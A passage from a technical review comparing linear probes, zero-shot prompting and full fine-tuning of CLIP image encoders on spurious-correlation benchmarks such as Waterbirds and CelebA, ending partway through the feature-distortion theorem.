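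Zhu and colleagues trained CLIP's ResNet-50 with CoOp, which freezes both encoders and learns 16 artificial word vectors to put in front of each class name. As in zero-shot classification, the final classifier is linear in the image embedding, just as a probe is. With ordinary ERM, it reached 61.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. So neither CLIP's ResNet-50 features nor the restriction to a linear classifier forces worst-group accuracy down to 7.9%, though Zhu and colleagues don't make this point themselves.

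The 93.5% average that goes with the 7.9% is suspicious too. It must be an adjusted average, because a classifier that gets 92.1% of even one of the smallest groups wrong makes at least 591 errors on the 5,794 test images, so its raw average could be at most 89.8%. A rule that used only the background would have an adjusted average of 95.0%, so the probe did worse than that rule on the mixture of images it was trained to classify. The other four probes in the table had averages between 95.6% and 97.6%.

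The most likely explanation for this result is that training stopped far short of the best fit, since a probe that had learned the shortcut well would show a different pattern. Zhang and Ré tried learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 and chose 0.001, the highest, which suggests that a higher rate might have done better. Rerunning the probe at higher rates would show whether this explanation is right. Until then, about 57% to 62% is a better estimate for an ERM probe on this encoder.

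### How the fitting changes the score

A linear probe sounds like a fixed procedure, but two people can fit one to the same features and get quite different worst-group accuracies.

Consider the learning rate and the scale of the features. Code waterbirds as $y=1$ and landbirds as $y=0$, and let $p$ be the probability of "waterbird" that the probe assigns to an image with features $h$. One step of gradient descent on that image changes the weights by

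$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y-p)\,h,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Now multiply all features by a constant $c$. The score becomes $c\,w^\top h$, and if we write $v = cw$ for the weights as they act on the original features, the step becomes

$$v \leftarrow v + c^2\eta\,(y-p)\,h.$$

Making the features ten times as long has the same effect as raising the learning rate a hundredfold, and Zhang and Ré's search covers a hundredfold range of learning rates. Their formula for the probe doesn't scale the encoder's embeddings to length one, so the same nominal learning rate could be adequate for ViT-L/14 and much too low for the ResNet-50. Their adapter scales its output to length one but then divides the similarities by a temperature of 0.01, which multiplies them by 100. This may be why the adapter trained well at the same learning rate, although it is also a more flexible classifier.

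Training length matters because a probe tends to learn the background before it learns the exceptions. Suppose that an image's features are the sum of a part for the bird and a part for the background, and that training starts from $w=0$ with centred features. At first $p$ is one half for every image, so all images pull on the weights equally hard, and the first full step goes along the difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird:

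$$\bar h_{\text{waterbird}} - \bar h_{\text{landbird}} = \Delta_{\text{bird}} + (0.95-0.05)\,\Delta_{\text{background}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{bird}}$ is the difference between the two kinds of bird and $\Delta_{\text{background}}$ is the difference between water and land. The background difference enters at 90% of its full strength, and the 56 waterbirds on land have hardly any influence. As training continues, $y-p$ shrinks for the images that the probe already classifies confidently. Misclassified birds on the wrong background therefore account for a growing share of each step, which pushes the weights away from the background. Stopping training early prevents much of this correction.

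A strong penalty on large weights can have the same effect, because it keeps the predicted probabilities near one half. It also makes the scale of the features important. A feature that varies a tenth as much as another needs a weight ten times as large to move the score by the same amount, and the penalty on its squared weight is a hundred times as high. If the background accounts for more of the variation in the features than the bird does, the penalty biases the probe towards the background.

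Standardization divides each feature by its standard deviation so that all features have the same scale. Whitening also removes the correlations between features. Holstege and colleagues compared both with unprocessed features and found that whitening generally gave the best worst-group accuracy. One exception was CelebA with features from DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, where standardization did about as well.

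The published training methods differ on all these points. Zhang and Ré used stochastic gradient descent in batches of 128 for at most 100 passes, or about 3,800 steps on Waterbirds. Zhu and colleagues started from the zero-shot weights and used a learning rate of only 0.0002, which they gradually lowered to zero. A low learning rate alone can't explain the 7.9%, so the starting point and the scale of the scores must also matter. Octadion and colleagues standardized the features and used L-BFGS, a solver that needs no learning rate and gives the same answer whatever the random seed, so the result depends only on the features, their scaling and the penalty.

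### Zero-shot scores depend on the prompt

The zero-shot baseline is even less stable. Zhu and colleagues measured it for the same two encoders and the same datasets with their own prompts, and obtained these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | CLIP encoder | Zhang and Ré | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 54.2 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0 | 55.0 |
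| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1 | 27.0 |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 6.0 | 38.0 |
| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | 4.0 | 48.0 |

The changes in wording are small. For Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré used "This is a picture of a [class name]" and Zhu and colleagues used "a type of bird, a photo of a [class name]". This change made a difference of almost 18 points with the ResNet-50 and less than one with ViT-L/14. For CelebA, both papers used "a photo of a celebrity with blond hair" for one class. Zhu and colleagues called the other class "non-blond hair". Zhang and Ré do not give their wording for that class, which may well explain the difference on CelebA.

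With ViT-L/14 on CelebA, whether the linear probe looks worse than zero-shot classification depends on the prompts. The probe's worst-group accuracy of 28.3% is 34 points below Zhang and Ré's zero-shot score but one point above Zhu and colleagues'. Zhu and colleagues' prompts also gave a much higher average accuracy, 85.9% against 71.9%. This fits the earlier point about how readily a classifier predicts "blond". Zhang and Ré's prompts probably lead to that prediction more often, which raises accuracy for blond men and lowers it for people with other hair colors.

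The evidence that probes do worse than zero-shot classification on CelebA is stronger for the ResNet-50, where the probe's 11.9% is far below both zero-shot results, 74.0% and 55.0%. The gain on Living-17 also remains when the prompt changes, but it shrinks from 80 points to 36 for ViT-L/14 and from 47 to 15 for the ResNet-50.

Naming the background in the prompt, as in "a waterbird on a land background", doesn't reliably help. It raised ResNet-50's score on Waterbirds from 36.6% to 55.9% in Zhang and Ré's experiments but lowered it from 54.2% to 46.4% in Zhu and colleagues'. Naming the gender in CelebA prompts raised ViT-L/14's score in both papers, by 10 and 40 points.

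Zhang and Ré chose their prompts by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images, so their zero-shot scores also depend on group labels. The scores measure how well zero-shot classification can do after a search for good wording, and someone without group labels could not tell which wording to keep.

### More recent measurements

Zhu and colleagues also tested probes on MetaShift and BAR (Biased Action Recognition), which Zhang and Ré did not use. In their version of MetaShift's cat-or-dog task, the link between animal and setting is weaker than in Waterbirds. The training set has 630 cats indoors and 153 outdoors, and 402 dogs indoors and 635 outdoors. BAR covers six actions, each tied to a type of place, such as climbing on rock walls. Its test pictures show the actions in other places, and its training set has only a few such pictures.

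| Dataset | CLIP encoder | Zero-shot | ERM probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 75.4 |
| MetaShift | ViT-L/14 | 93.2 | 84.6 |
| BAR | ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 54.9 |
| BAR | ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 89.0 |

The probe scores below zero-shot classification in three of the four rows, but these datasets are small. The ResNet-50's two MetaShift scores correspond exactly to 56 and 49 of the 65 outdoor cats in the test set, so the eleven-point loss is a difference of seven pictures. Each BAR score also matches a whole number of correct answers out of the 82 pictures of throwing. As on Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 probe does worse than the zero-shot classifier, with 16 fewer pictures right, and the ViT-L/14 probe does better, with 6 more.

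Octadion and colleagues fitted their standardized probe to CLIP's ViT-B/32 in 2026. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was between 30% and 63%. The lower bound is their cutoff for keeping an ERM probe in the analysis, and the upper bound is the lowest result among the group-robust methods. Zhu and colleagues' result for the same encoder, 56.8%, falls within this range.

Their overall accuracies on CelebA give a rough estimate of the CLIP probe's accuracy on blond men. They resampled the test images so that blond men made up 47.5% of them, and the probe was right 67.7% of the time. Even if it made no mistakes on anyone else, it must have recognised at least about 32% of the blond men, since $(67.7-52.5)/47.5 \approx 0.32$. If it did as well on the other groups as their ResNet-50, the figure is about 37%. So a fully fitted probe on a fairly small CLIP encoder seems to have done better than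 Zhang and Ré's probe on the much larger ViT-L/14, which got 28.3%. It is still a poor result, though the ViT-B/16 that they took from ordinary ImageNet training did worse, at 26.3%.

The higher scores on frozen CLIP features come from other ways of training the classifier. For example, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reports 88.9% on Waterbirds for a CLIP model with a ConvNeXt encoder, a modern convolutional network. That classifier used AFR (automatic feature reweighting), which refits the last layer with extra weight on images that an ERM model classifies poorly.

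Plain ERM probes on CLIP mostly score between 57% and 69% on Waterbirds, which overlaps with the range for ResNet-50s fully fine-tuned with ERM. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* compares the two directly, and its fully fine-tuned ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, scored 73.1% against the CLIP probe's 56.9%. When the background matched the label in every training image, the two were nearly level, at 34.3% and 32.2%. Zero-shot CLIP, which was not trained on the biased data, scored higher than both, at 43.5%.

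## The same CLIP encoder probed and fully fine-tuned

To measure the effect of freezing an encoder, researchers have to probe and fully fine-tune the same encoder on the same biased images. Few have done this for CLIP, and many papers still compare different networks. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), for example, reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 74.9% for a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 and 31.5% for zero-shot CLIP. Nearly all of that lead came from the 240 training images that break the correlation. When they were removed, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 33.4%.

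### Training only the projection layers

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of adapting two CLIP models to Waterbirds, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a ViT-L/14 (at 336 pixels). They trained only the projections into the shared image-text space, for the baselines as well as for their own method, so the study doesn't compare probing with full fine-tuning.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the adjusted average in parentheses. Yang and colleagues stopped each run where validation worst-group accuracy was highest, so they needed group labels to select every trained model. The second column shows which methods also need them for training.

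| Training loss | Group labels in training | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | no | 44.9 (90.8) | 34.0 (88.5) |
| ERM | no | 54.4 (93.5) | 58.1 (96.8) |
| CLIP's contrastive loss | no | 77.1 (81.3) | 89.7 (97.2) |
| Language-based loss | no | 77.5 (84.7) | 89.7 (97.1) |
| Image-based variant | yes | 77.5 (83.2) | 90.5 (96.9) |
| GroupDRO | yes | 73.7 (83.3) | 90.8 (94.1) |

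All of these models are in effect linear classifiers on frozen features. Let $h(x)$ be the encoder's output, $W$ the image projection, and $t_{\text{water}}$ and $t_{\text{land}}$ the text vectors of the two classes. CLIP labels the bird a waterbird when

$$(t_{\text{water}}-t_{\text{land}})^\top W h(x) > 0.$$

Scaling the image vector to length one divides the left side by a positive number, so it changes no decision. Once training has fixed $W$ and the text vectors, the rule is a weighted sum of the entries of $h(x)$, and a linear probe could have learned the same weights. We therefore can't use this comparison to measure the effect of freezing. The training loss, however, had a large effect. On the same frozen ViT-L/14 features, the linear rule learned with ERM had 58.1% worst-group accuracy, and the one learned with the contrastive loss had 89.7%.

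Yang and colleagues write that, in preliminary experiments, freezing both encoders gave better average and worst-group accuracy on all their datasets. They publish no numbers for this, so it's hard to know how well they tuned the unfrozen versions.

### The language-based loss and its 23-point gain

Their own method adds further terms to CLIP's contrastive loss. Each term takes an embedding $a_i$, a set $P$ of embeddings that should be close to it and a set $Q$ that should be far away, and minimizes

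$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{i,\;p\in P}\left[\log\frac{e^{a_i^\top a_p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'\in P}e^{a_i^\top a_{p'}/\tau}+\sum_{q\in Q}e^{a_i^\top a_q/\tau}}\right].$$

One term applies this to images, with pictures of the same class in $P$ and pictures of the other class in $Q$. Another does the same with the text descriptions of the classes. The term for the spurious attribute also works on text, pulling together descriptions of the same group and pushing apart descriptions of different groups, so that a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water no longer have nearly identical text vectors. This is meant to separate the background from the class name in text, and through the shared embedding space, in images too.

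This requires someone to name the misleading attribute but not to label it in each image. To find candidates, Yang and colleagues run an object detector over the images and look for objects whose absence lowers the model's accuracy. A person then decides whether each object is a misleading cue or a proper part of the class. The image-based variant in the table applies the last term to image vectors instead, which requires a background label for every training image.

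The reported gain over ERM for the ResNet-50 is 23 points, from 54.4% to 77.5%. Training with CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss already reaches 77.1%, so the new terms add 0.4 points. For the ViT-L/14, the language-based version adds nothing to worst-group accuracy and the image-based version adds 0.8 points. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from replacing the classification loss with CLIP's pretraining loss.

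The abstract's claim that average accuracy stays the same as with ERM holds for the ViT-L/14 but not for the ResNet-50, whose average fell from 93.5% to 84.7%, and to 81.3% with the plain contrastive loss. Birds on their usual background make up 95% of the adjusted average, so the ResNet-50 must have closed the gap between groups partly by getting worse on these easier birds, with accuracy dropping from about 95% to 81%.

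The zero-shot ViT-L/14 may have had so much to gain without such a sacrifice because much of its problem was a general tendency to label birds as landbirds, whatever the background, and even modest training can correct that. It correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 90.2% on water, but only 55.6% of waterbirds on water and 34.0% on land.

Yang and colleagues also support the new terms with heat maps of the image regions that drive each class score. They score how well the correct class's map overlaps the bird relative to the wrong class's map, with 0.5 meaning equally well. For the ResNet-50's worst group, landbirds on water, the score was 0.128 after plain contrastive training and 0.499 with the language-based loss, though accuracy was almost the same. Heat maps seem to be a poor guide to worst-group accuracy, since the ViT-L/14 trained with ERM scored 0.680 on its worst group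 but misclassified 42% of it.

A small test on ImageNet shows that ERM is not always weaker than the language-based loss. The zero-shot ResNet-50 often confused baby pacifiers with water bottles when no baby was in the picture, and classified only 30.8% of those pictures correctly. After ERM training of the projections on these two classes, accuracy rose to 96.2%, the same as with the language-based loss. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so small differences between methods would not show up.

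### One encoder trained both ways with ERM

In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear probe to CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder on Waterbirds and also fine-tuned all the encoder's weights, using several optimizers (rules that turn gradients into weight changes). The probe was a logistic regression, and they searched over the strength of its weight penalty. For full fine-tuning, they made 20 passes through the data and tried six learning rates per optimizer. They kept the learning rate, and usually the stopping point, that gave the highest accuracy on validation images with the same bias as the training set, a selection method that uses no group labels.

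Kumar and colleagues report "out-of-distribution accuracy" for Waterbirds without saying how they compute it, but it is almost certainly worst-group accuracy. The probe scores 60.4% on this measure and 96.6% on images with the training set's proportions. Even if all its errors on those images were on landbirds on water, the probe would get at least 65% of the balanced test set right, so 60.4% cannot be plain test accuracy. They also give 89.3% as the best earlier result, which is the worst-group accuracy of the base transformer fine-tuned by Ghosal and colleagues.

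| CLIP ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy with training proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 60.4 | 96.6 |
| All weights, LARS | 48.6 | 97.1 |
| All weights, SGD without momentum | 59.2 | 97.1 |
| All weights, SGD | 62.5 ± 5.0 | 97.2 |
| All weights, LAMB | 64.0 | 97.8 |
| All weights, AdamW | 71.9 ± 2.4 | 97.7 |
| All but the first layer, AdamW | 69.5 | 97.8 |
| All but the first layer, SGD | 73.7 ± 1.1 | 97.8 |
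| All but the first layer, SGD without momentum | 80.4 | 97.9 |

(The ranges are 90% confidence intervals from three runs.)

Full fine-tuning with AdamW beats the probe by 11.5 points, but with SGD the two are too close to tell which is better. Some of AdamW's lead may reflect a weak probe, since Zhu and colleagues got 66.5% from a probe on the same encoder when they used group labels to choose the stopping point. Full fine-tuning with AdamW is still about five points better than that probe, while full fine-tuning with SGD is worse.

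The fine-tuned versions differ by 32 points in worst-group accuracy but by only 0.8 points in ordinary accuracy, so ordinary accuracy alone would give little reason to prefer one optimizer to another.

### Why the optimizer and the first layer matter

SGD and AdamW differ in how far they move each weight. If $m$ combines the recent gradients of a weight $\theta$ and $v$ is a running average of their squares, the two rules are

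$$\text{SGD:}\;\; \theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\, m, \qquad \text{AdamW:}\;\; \theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one weight's gradients are five times as large as another's, SGD moves it five times as far, while AdamW moves both about the same distance because the size of the gradient largely cancels out.

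Kumar and colleagues found that in CLIP's vision transformers the first layer, which turns patches of pixels into vectors, has much larger gradients than the other layers, about five times as large by their estimate. With SGD, a learning rate high enough to train the rest of the network therefore changes the first layer too much.

To test this explanation, they froze the first layer, which holds 0.7% of the weights, and trained everything else with SGD. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.7%. Dividing that layer's learning rate by five instead of freezing it raised accuracy nearly as much, to 71.7%. Freezing the layer under AdamW did not help, which fits the idea that AdamW already keeps that layer from changing too much.

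The explanation is probably incomplete. LARS and LAMB also adjust the step size layer by layer, which should fix the same problem, but LAMB gained little over SGD and LARS did much worse. The best result, 80.4%, came from also leaving out momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Leaving it out may not reliably help, though. It made no clear difference when the first layer was trainable, and it lowered the score of a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k from 82.4% to 76.6%.

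A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers seems to partly explain why fine-tuning with SGD does worse than fine-tuning with AdamW. Kumar and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 once with SGD and once with AdamW, then fine-tuned both on Waterbirds. The AdamW-pretrained network scored 56.9% after fine-tuning with SGD and 65.6% with AdamW. The gap was smaller for the SGD-pretrained network, which scored 63.4% with SGD and 66.4% with AdamW.

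The optimizer matters even more for CLIP's ViT-L/14, which scored 65.0% after full fine-tuning with SGD, 85.2% with AdamW, and 86.8% with a frozen first layer and SGD without momentum. Kumar and colleagues did not probe this encoder, but Zhang and Ré's probe reached 65.9%. Across the two papers, the fine-tuned model is either level with the probe or about 20 points ahead, depending on the optimizer. Tuning with group labels can't explain the lead, since Zhang and Ré used them to choose their probe's settings and Kumar and colleagues did not.

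### A loss that balances the groups

The other matched pair comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained both a linear layer and a whole network with their group-balancing method. The method first infers the groups. It removes the part of each image's features that lies along the text vectors of the class names, then trains a classifier on what remains. Without the class information, that classifier has to rely on the background, so the images it gets wrong are likely to be minority images. On Waterbirds, this step identified 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land and a somewhat larger number of other images.

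A second classifier then learns to predict the inferred group $g$ of each image. During training, Zhu and colleagues add $\tau\ln\beta_g$ to its score for group $g$, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training set and $\tau$ is close to 1. This offset is about −4.6 for a group with 1% of the images and about −0.4 for one with 70%, so the classifier must learn a higher score for the rare group to compensate. At test time, they remove the offset and sum the scores for each class's groups to get the class score.

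With this loss, freezing the encoder made hardly any difference: the linear layer scored 84.3% on Waterbirds and the fully fine-tuned network 83.7%. Zhu and colleagues do not name the encoder for this comparison, but the linear scores exactly match their results for CLIP's ResNet-50. They selected the models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

One weakness is that all the experiments reportedly used SGD. If CLIP's ResNet-50 behaves like its transformers, the fully fine-tuned version might have done better with AdamW.

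### The matched pairs in one table

Kumar and colleagues also compared the probe with full fine-tuning on four datasets that test other changes between training and deployment. In their version of Living-17, the test animals belong to kinds absent from training. For example, the training bears are black and sloth bears, while the test bears are brown and polar bears. In DomainNet, the model trains on sketches and is tested on photographs. In FMoW, it classifies the kind of place shown in a satellite image and is tested on images of Africa. In Camelyon, it detects tumours in tissue and is tested on samples from new hospitals.

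The first five rows below come from Kumar and colleagues and the last three from Zhu and colleagues. The main figure is worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, and accuracy on the changed test set for the others. The figure in parentheses is accuracy on data like the training data in the first five rows, and average accuracy in the last three.

| CLIP encoder | Dataset | Loss | Linear probe | All weights, SGD | All weights, AdamW |
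|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | ERM | 60.4 (96.6) | 62.5 (97.2) | 71.9 (97.7) |
| ViT-B/16 | Living-17 | ERM | 86.2 (97.8) | 80.0 (97.8) | 82.8 (98.1) |
| ViT-B/16 | DomainNet | ERM | 89.1 (94.5) | 72.8 (88.8) | 89.2 (95.0) |
| ViT-B/16 | FMoW | ERM | 29.0 (47.2) | 37.3 (67.0) | 40.7 (70.1) |
| ViT-B/16 | Camelyon | ERM | 92.6 (96.1) | 86.8 (99.4) | 95.7 (99.5) |
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | Group-balancing | 84.3 (88.3) | 83.7 (89.8) | – |
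| ResNet-50 | CelebA | Group-balancing | 91.1 (92.1) | 91.8 (93.2) | – |
| ResNet-50 | MetaShift | Group-balancing | 90.8 (94.7) | 89.5 (95.2) | – |

This evidence is thin. It comes from two papers and two encoders, and only one row pairs ordinary ERM with a standard test of spurious correlations. There may be other pairs in the literature, but these are enough to show that the answer varies. Averaged over the five ERM datasets, the probe scores 71.5%, full fine-tuning with SGD scores 67.9%, and full fine-tuning with AdamW scores 76.0%. Freezing the encoder therefore appears to protect the model when compared with SGD fine-tuning, but to hurt it when compared with AdamW.

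The probe's clearest advantage is on Living-17, where it beats both fine-tuned models on kinds of animal not seen in training, although all three are about equally accurate on the kinds they were trained on. Its clearest disadvantage is on FMoW, but there it also does badly on ordinary test images (47.2%, against 70.1% for the model fine-tuned with AdamW). A linear classifier probably can't extract the information it needs for FMoW from CLIP's frozen features, which is a different problem from relying on a misleading cue.

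On Waterbirds, no matched comparison of frozen and fully fine-tuned CLIP encoders shows a clear benefit from freezing. Similarly, Aniraj and colleagues found that full fine-tuning beat the frozen encoder for DINOv2.

### Other fine-tuning recipes

Full fine-tuning of CLIP looks much worse in a wider comparison of pretraining methods. *Change is Hard* (2023) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for networks that started from different pretrained weights. The last column gives the result of DFR, which refits the final layer on balanced groups.

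| Network | Pretraining | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ImageNet-1k labels | 76.5 | 90.2 |
| ResNet | DINO on ImageNet-1k, no labels | 72.9 | 89.1 |
| Vision transformer | DINO on ImageNet-1k, no labels | 63.9 | 90.2 |
| Vision transformer | SWAG hashtags | 82.7 | 87.5 |
| Vision transformer | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 40.4 | 78.2 |
| Vision transformer | CLIP, LAION-2B data | 39.6 | 75.5 |

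With ERM, the two CLIP models score more than 20 points below every other network in the table, and in another set of results in the paper, OpenAI's CLIP scores only 26.5%. ERM probes on CLIP transformers score between 57% and 69%, so going by this comparison, freezing the encoder would help a great deal. That contradicts Kumar and colleagues' results, where fine-tuning all the weights of ViT-B/16 gave 62.5% to 71.9%.

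It is unclear which result is more typical. The SWAG transformer has the highest ERM score in the table, so large-scale pretraining on web images isn't generally the problem. The high DFR scores suggest that the fine-tuned CLIP encoders retain much of the information about the bird, even though the ERM classifier uses it poorly. CLIP may be easier to damage with an unsuitable fine-tuning recipe, which would fit both its sensitivity to the optimizer and the theory that fine-tuning distorts pretrained features.

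### Class balancing

Recipes also differ in how often the network sees each class. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, and CelebA has 5.7 non-blond faces for every blond one. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of balancing the classes during full fine-tuning. Their image networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and none was a CLIP model. They trained with AdamW and without early stopping.

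Balancing classes requires class labels but not group labels. One can discard images from the larger class (subsetting), draw images from the smaller class more often (upsampling) or give the smaller class more weight in the loss (upweighting). Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average, but subsetting behaves differently, and whether it helps depends on which class contains the minority group.

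On Waterbirds, subsetting discards about 70% of the landbirds. About 56 of the 184 landbirds on water remain, and worst-group accuracy falls. On CelebA, it discards only people who aren't blond, so all 1,387 blond men stay and their share of the training set rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. Subsetting was the best method on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% for a ConvNeXt-V2.

With upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed as training continued and ended up no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted to the few blond men, whose images appeared far more often in training once the classes were balanced. On Waterbirds, a mixture of methods worked best, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%. It first cuts the landbirds to twice the number of waterbirds, then samples both classes equally.

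Balancing also changed the effect of model size. With a suitable balancing method, larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks had higher worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. Without one, increasing the size barely changed worst-group accuracy or lowered it. LaBonte and colleagues also tested ResNets of several sizes on Waterbirds, training either the last layer or all the weights. In both cases, balancing increased the benefit of using a larger network.

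These results matter for CLIP on CelebA, where ERM probes may miss blond men partly because they rarely predict "blond" for anyone. Class balancing addresses that cause but leaves the correlation between hair color and gender in place. Comparing a probe with a fully fine-tuned CLIP, both trained with ERM on balanced classes, would therefore help separate the two causes. The only matched comparison on CelebA, from Zhu and colleagues, used a loss that also corrects for inferred groups, so it can't separate them.

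## The theory that fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

The matched comparisons on Waterbirds gave little support to freezing CLIP's encoder. The best-known argument for freezing comes from other kinds of data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that full fine-tuning changes the features of images like the training images more than those of other images. The new classifier then fits the changed features and does badly on the rest. (Kumar is also the first author of the optimizer study in the previous section.)

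### The ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared probes with fully fine-tuned networks on ten distribution shifts, in which the test images differ systematically from the training images. They chose all settings by accuracy on images like the training images. In the table, MoCo-v2 and MoCo-TP are encoders pretrained on unlabelled images, from ImageNet and satellites respectively. The last two columns give percentage accuracy on the shifted images.

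| Training images | Shifted test images | Encoder | Fine-tuned | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, similar objects from another collection | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a near-copy of CIFAR-10 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 | New kinds of the same things | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 | New kinds of the same animals | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
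| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | MoCo-TP ResNet-50 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a near-copy of ImageNet | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, paintings and cartoons | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, unusually hard photographs | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 27.8 | 45.7 |

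Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on new images similar to the training data, and linear probing averaged 82.9%. On shifted images, linear probing did better, averaging 66.2% compared with 59.3% for fine-tuning. The only exceptions were the two near-copies of the original datasets, which have hardly any shift and on which fine-tuning did better.

Most of the probe's lead comes from the five shifts tested with a CLIP encoder, where the probe averages 62.4% and the fine-tuned network 49.5%. On the other five, the averages are 70.0% and 69.0%, though the probe leads by about 3.5 points if CIFAR-10.1 is excluded. Fine-tuning may harm CLIP's features more than those of other encoders, or the five datasets used with CLIP may involve larger shifts.

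Distortion probably explains only part of the biggest gap, on DomainNet, and the training recipe may account for a good part of it. The fine-tuned network did worse than the probe even on sketches like those it was trained on, 84.5% against 89.4%, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the small training set of about 20,000 images. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, got only 76.1% on the sketches when they fine-tuned the same encoder. In the later optimizer study by Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning a CLIP transformer on DomainNet with AdamW instead of SGD raised accuracy on the shifted images by 16 points.

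The ten shifts mostly test whether a classifier works on new kinds of images, such as polar bears after training on black bears. None was built to test whether a classifier relies on a misleading cue. Neither the ten shifts nor the additional experiments in the paper's appendix include Waterbirds or CelebA.

### How fine-tuning separates the features from the head

Kumar and colleagues explain their results with a very simple network,

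$$f(x) = v^\top B x.$$

The input $x$ has $d$ entries. The matrix $B$ plays the part of the encoder and turns $x$ into $k$ features, and the vector $v$, called the head, is the linear classifier on top. Pretraining supplies the starting value $B_0$. The task is to predict a number $y$, and the loss is the squared error. If $r_i = v^\top B x_i - y_i$ is the error on training example $i$, the gradients of the total loss are

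$$\nabla_v = 2\sum_i r_i\, B x_i, \qquad \nabla_B = 2\sum_i r_i\, v\, x_i^\top.$$

Now take a direction $u$ that is perpendicular to every training input, so that $x_i^\top u = 0$ for all $i$. Then

$$\nabla_B\, u = 2\sum_i r_i\, v\,(x_i^\top u) = 0.$$

Gradient descent therefore leaves the features of $u$ at their pretrained value, $B_0u$, however long training lasts. But the network's output for $u$ is $v^\top B_0 u$, and fine-tuning does change the head $v$. The head adapts to the training features as they change, while in the unseen directions it is applied to the original pretrained features. A linear probe avoids this mismatch because it changes none of the features.

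Suppose a model has two input directions and one pretrained feature, $B_0 = (1, 1)$, and the correct rule is $y = 4x_1 + 4x_2$. This feature is perfect, since multiplying it by 4 gives the rule. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with label 4, so training covers the first direction but not the second.

The probe keeps $B$ at $(1,1)$, so fitting it means solving $v \cdot 1 = 4$. This gives $v = 4$ and overall weights $vB = (4, 4)$. For the unseen input $(0, 1)$, the probe predicts 4, which is correct.

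Fine-tuning also adjusts $B = (b_1, b_2)$. Let the head start at $v = 1$. The training output is $v b_1$. Since $v$ and $b_1$ start equal and enter this product in the same way, they receive equal gradients and stay equal. They rise until $v = b_1 = 2$, where the output reaches 4, while $b_2$ stays at 1. The overall weights are then $(4, 2)$, so the network is right on the training input but predicts 2 for $(0, 1)$ instead of 4. Stopping early would not help, because the prediction for $(0, 1)$ equals $v$, which only rises from 1 to 2.

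### The theorem

The general result is a lower limit on the error of fine-tuning. It assumes that

- the correct rule is $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$, with $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ as its overall weights;
- the rows of $B_0$ and $B_\star$ are perpendicular and have length one (which the example ignored to keep its numbers round), and after a suitable rotation the two matrices differ by at most $\epsilon$;
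- the training inputs span fewer than $d-k$ dimensions;
- the shifted inputs vary in every direction, so that the matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is invertible;
- training takes infinitely small steps.

Then at every moment of fine-tuning, the average squared error on shifted data, $L_{\text{ood}}$, satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\; \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

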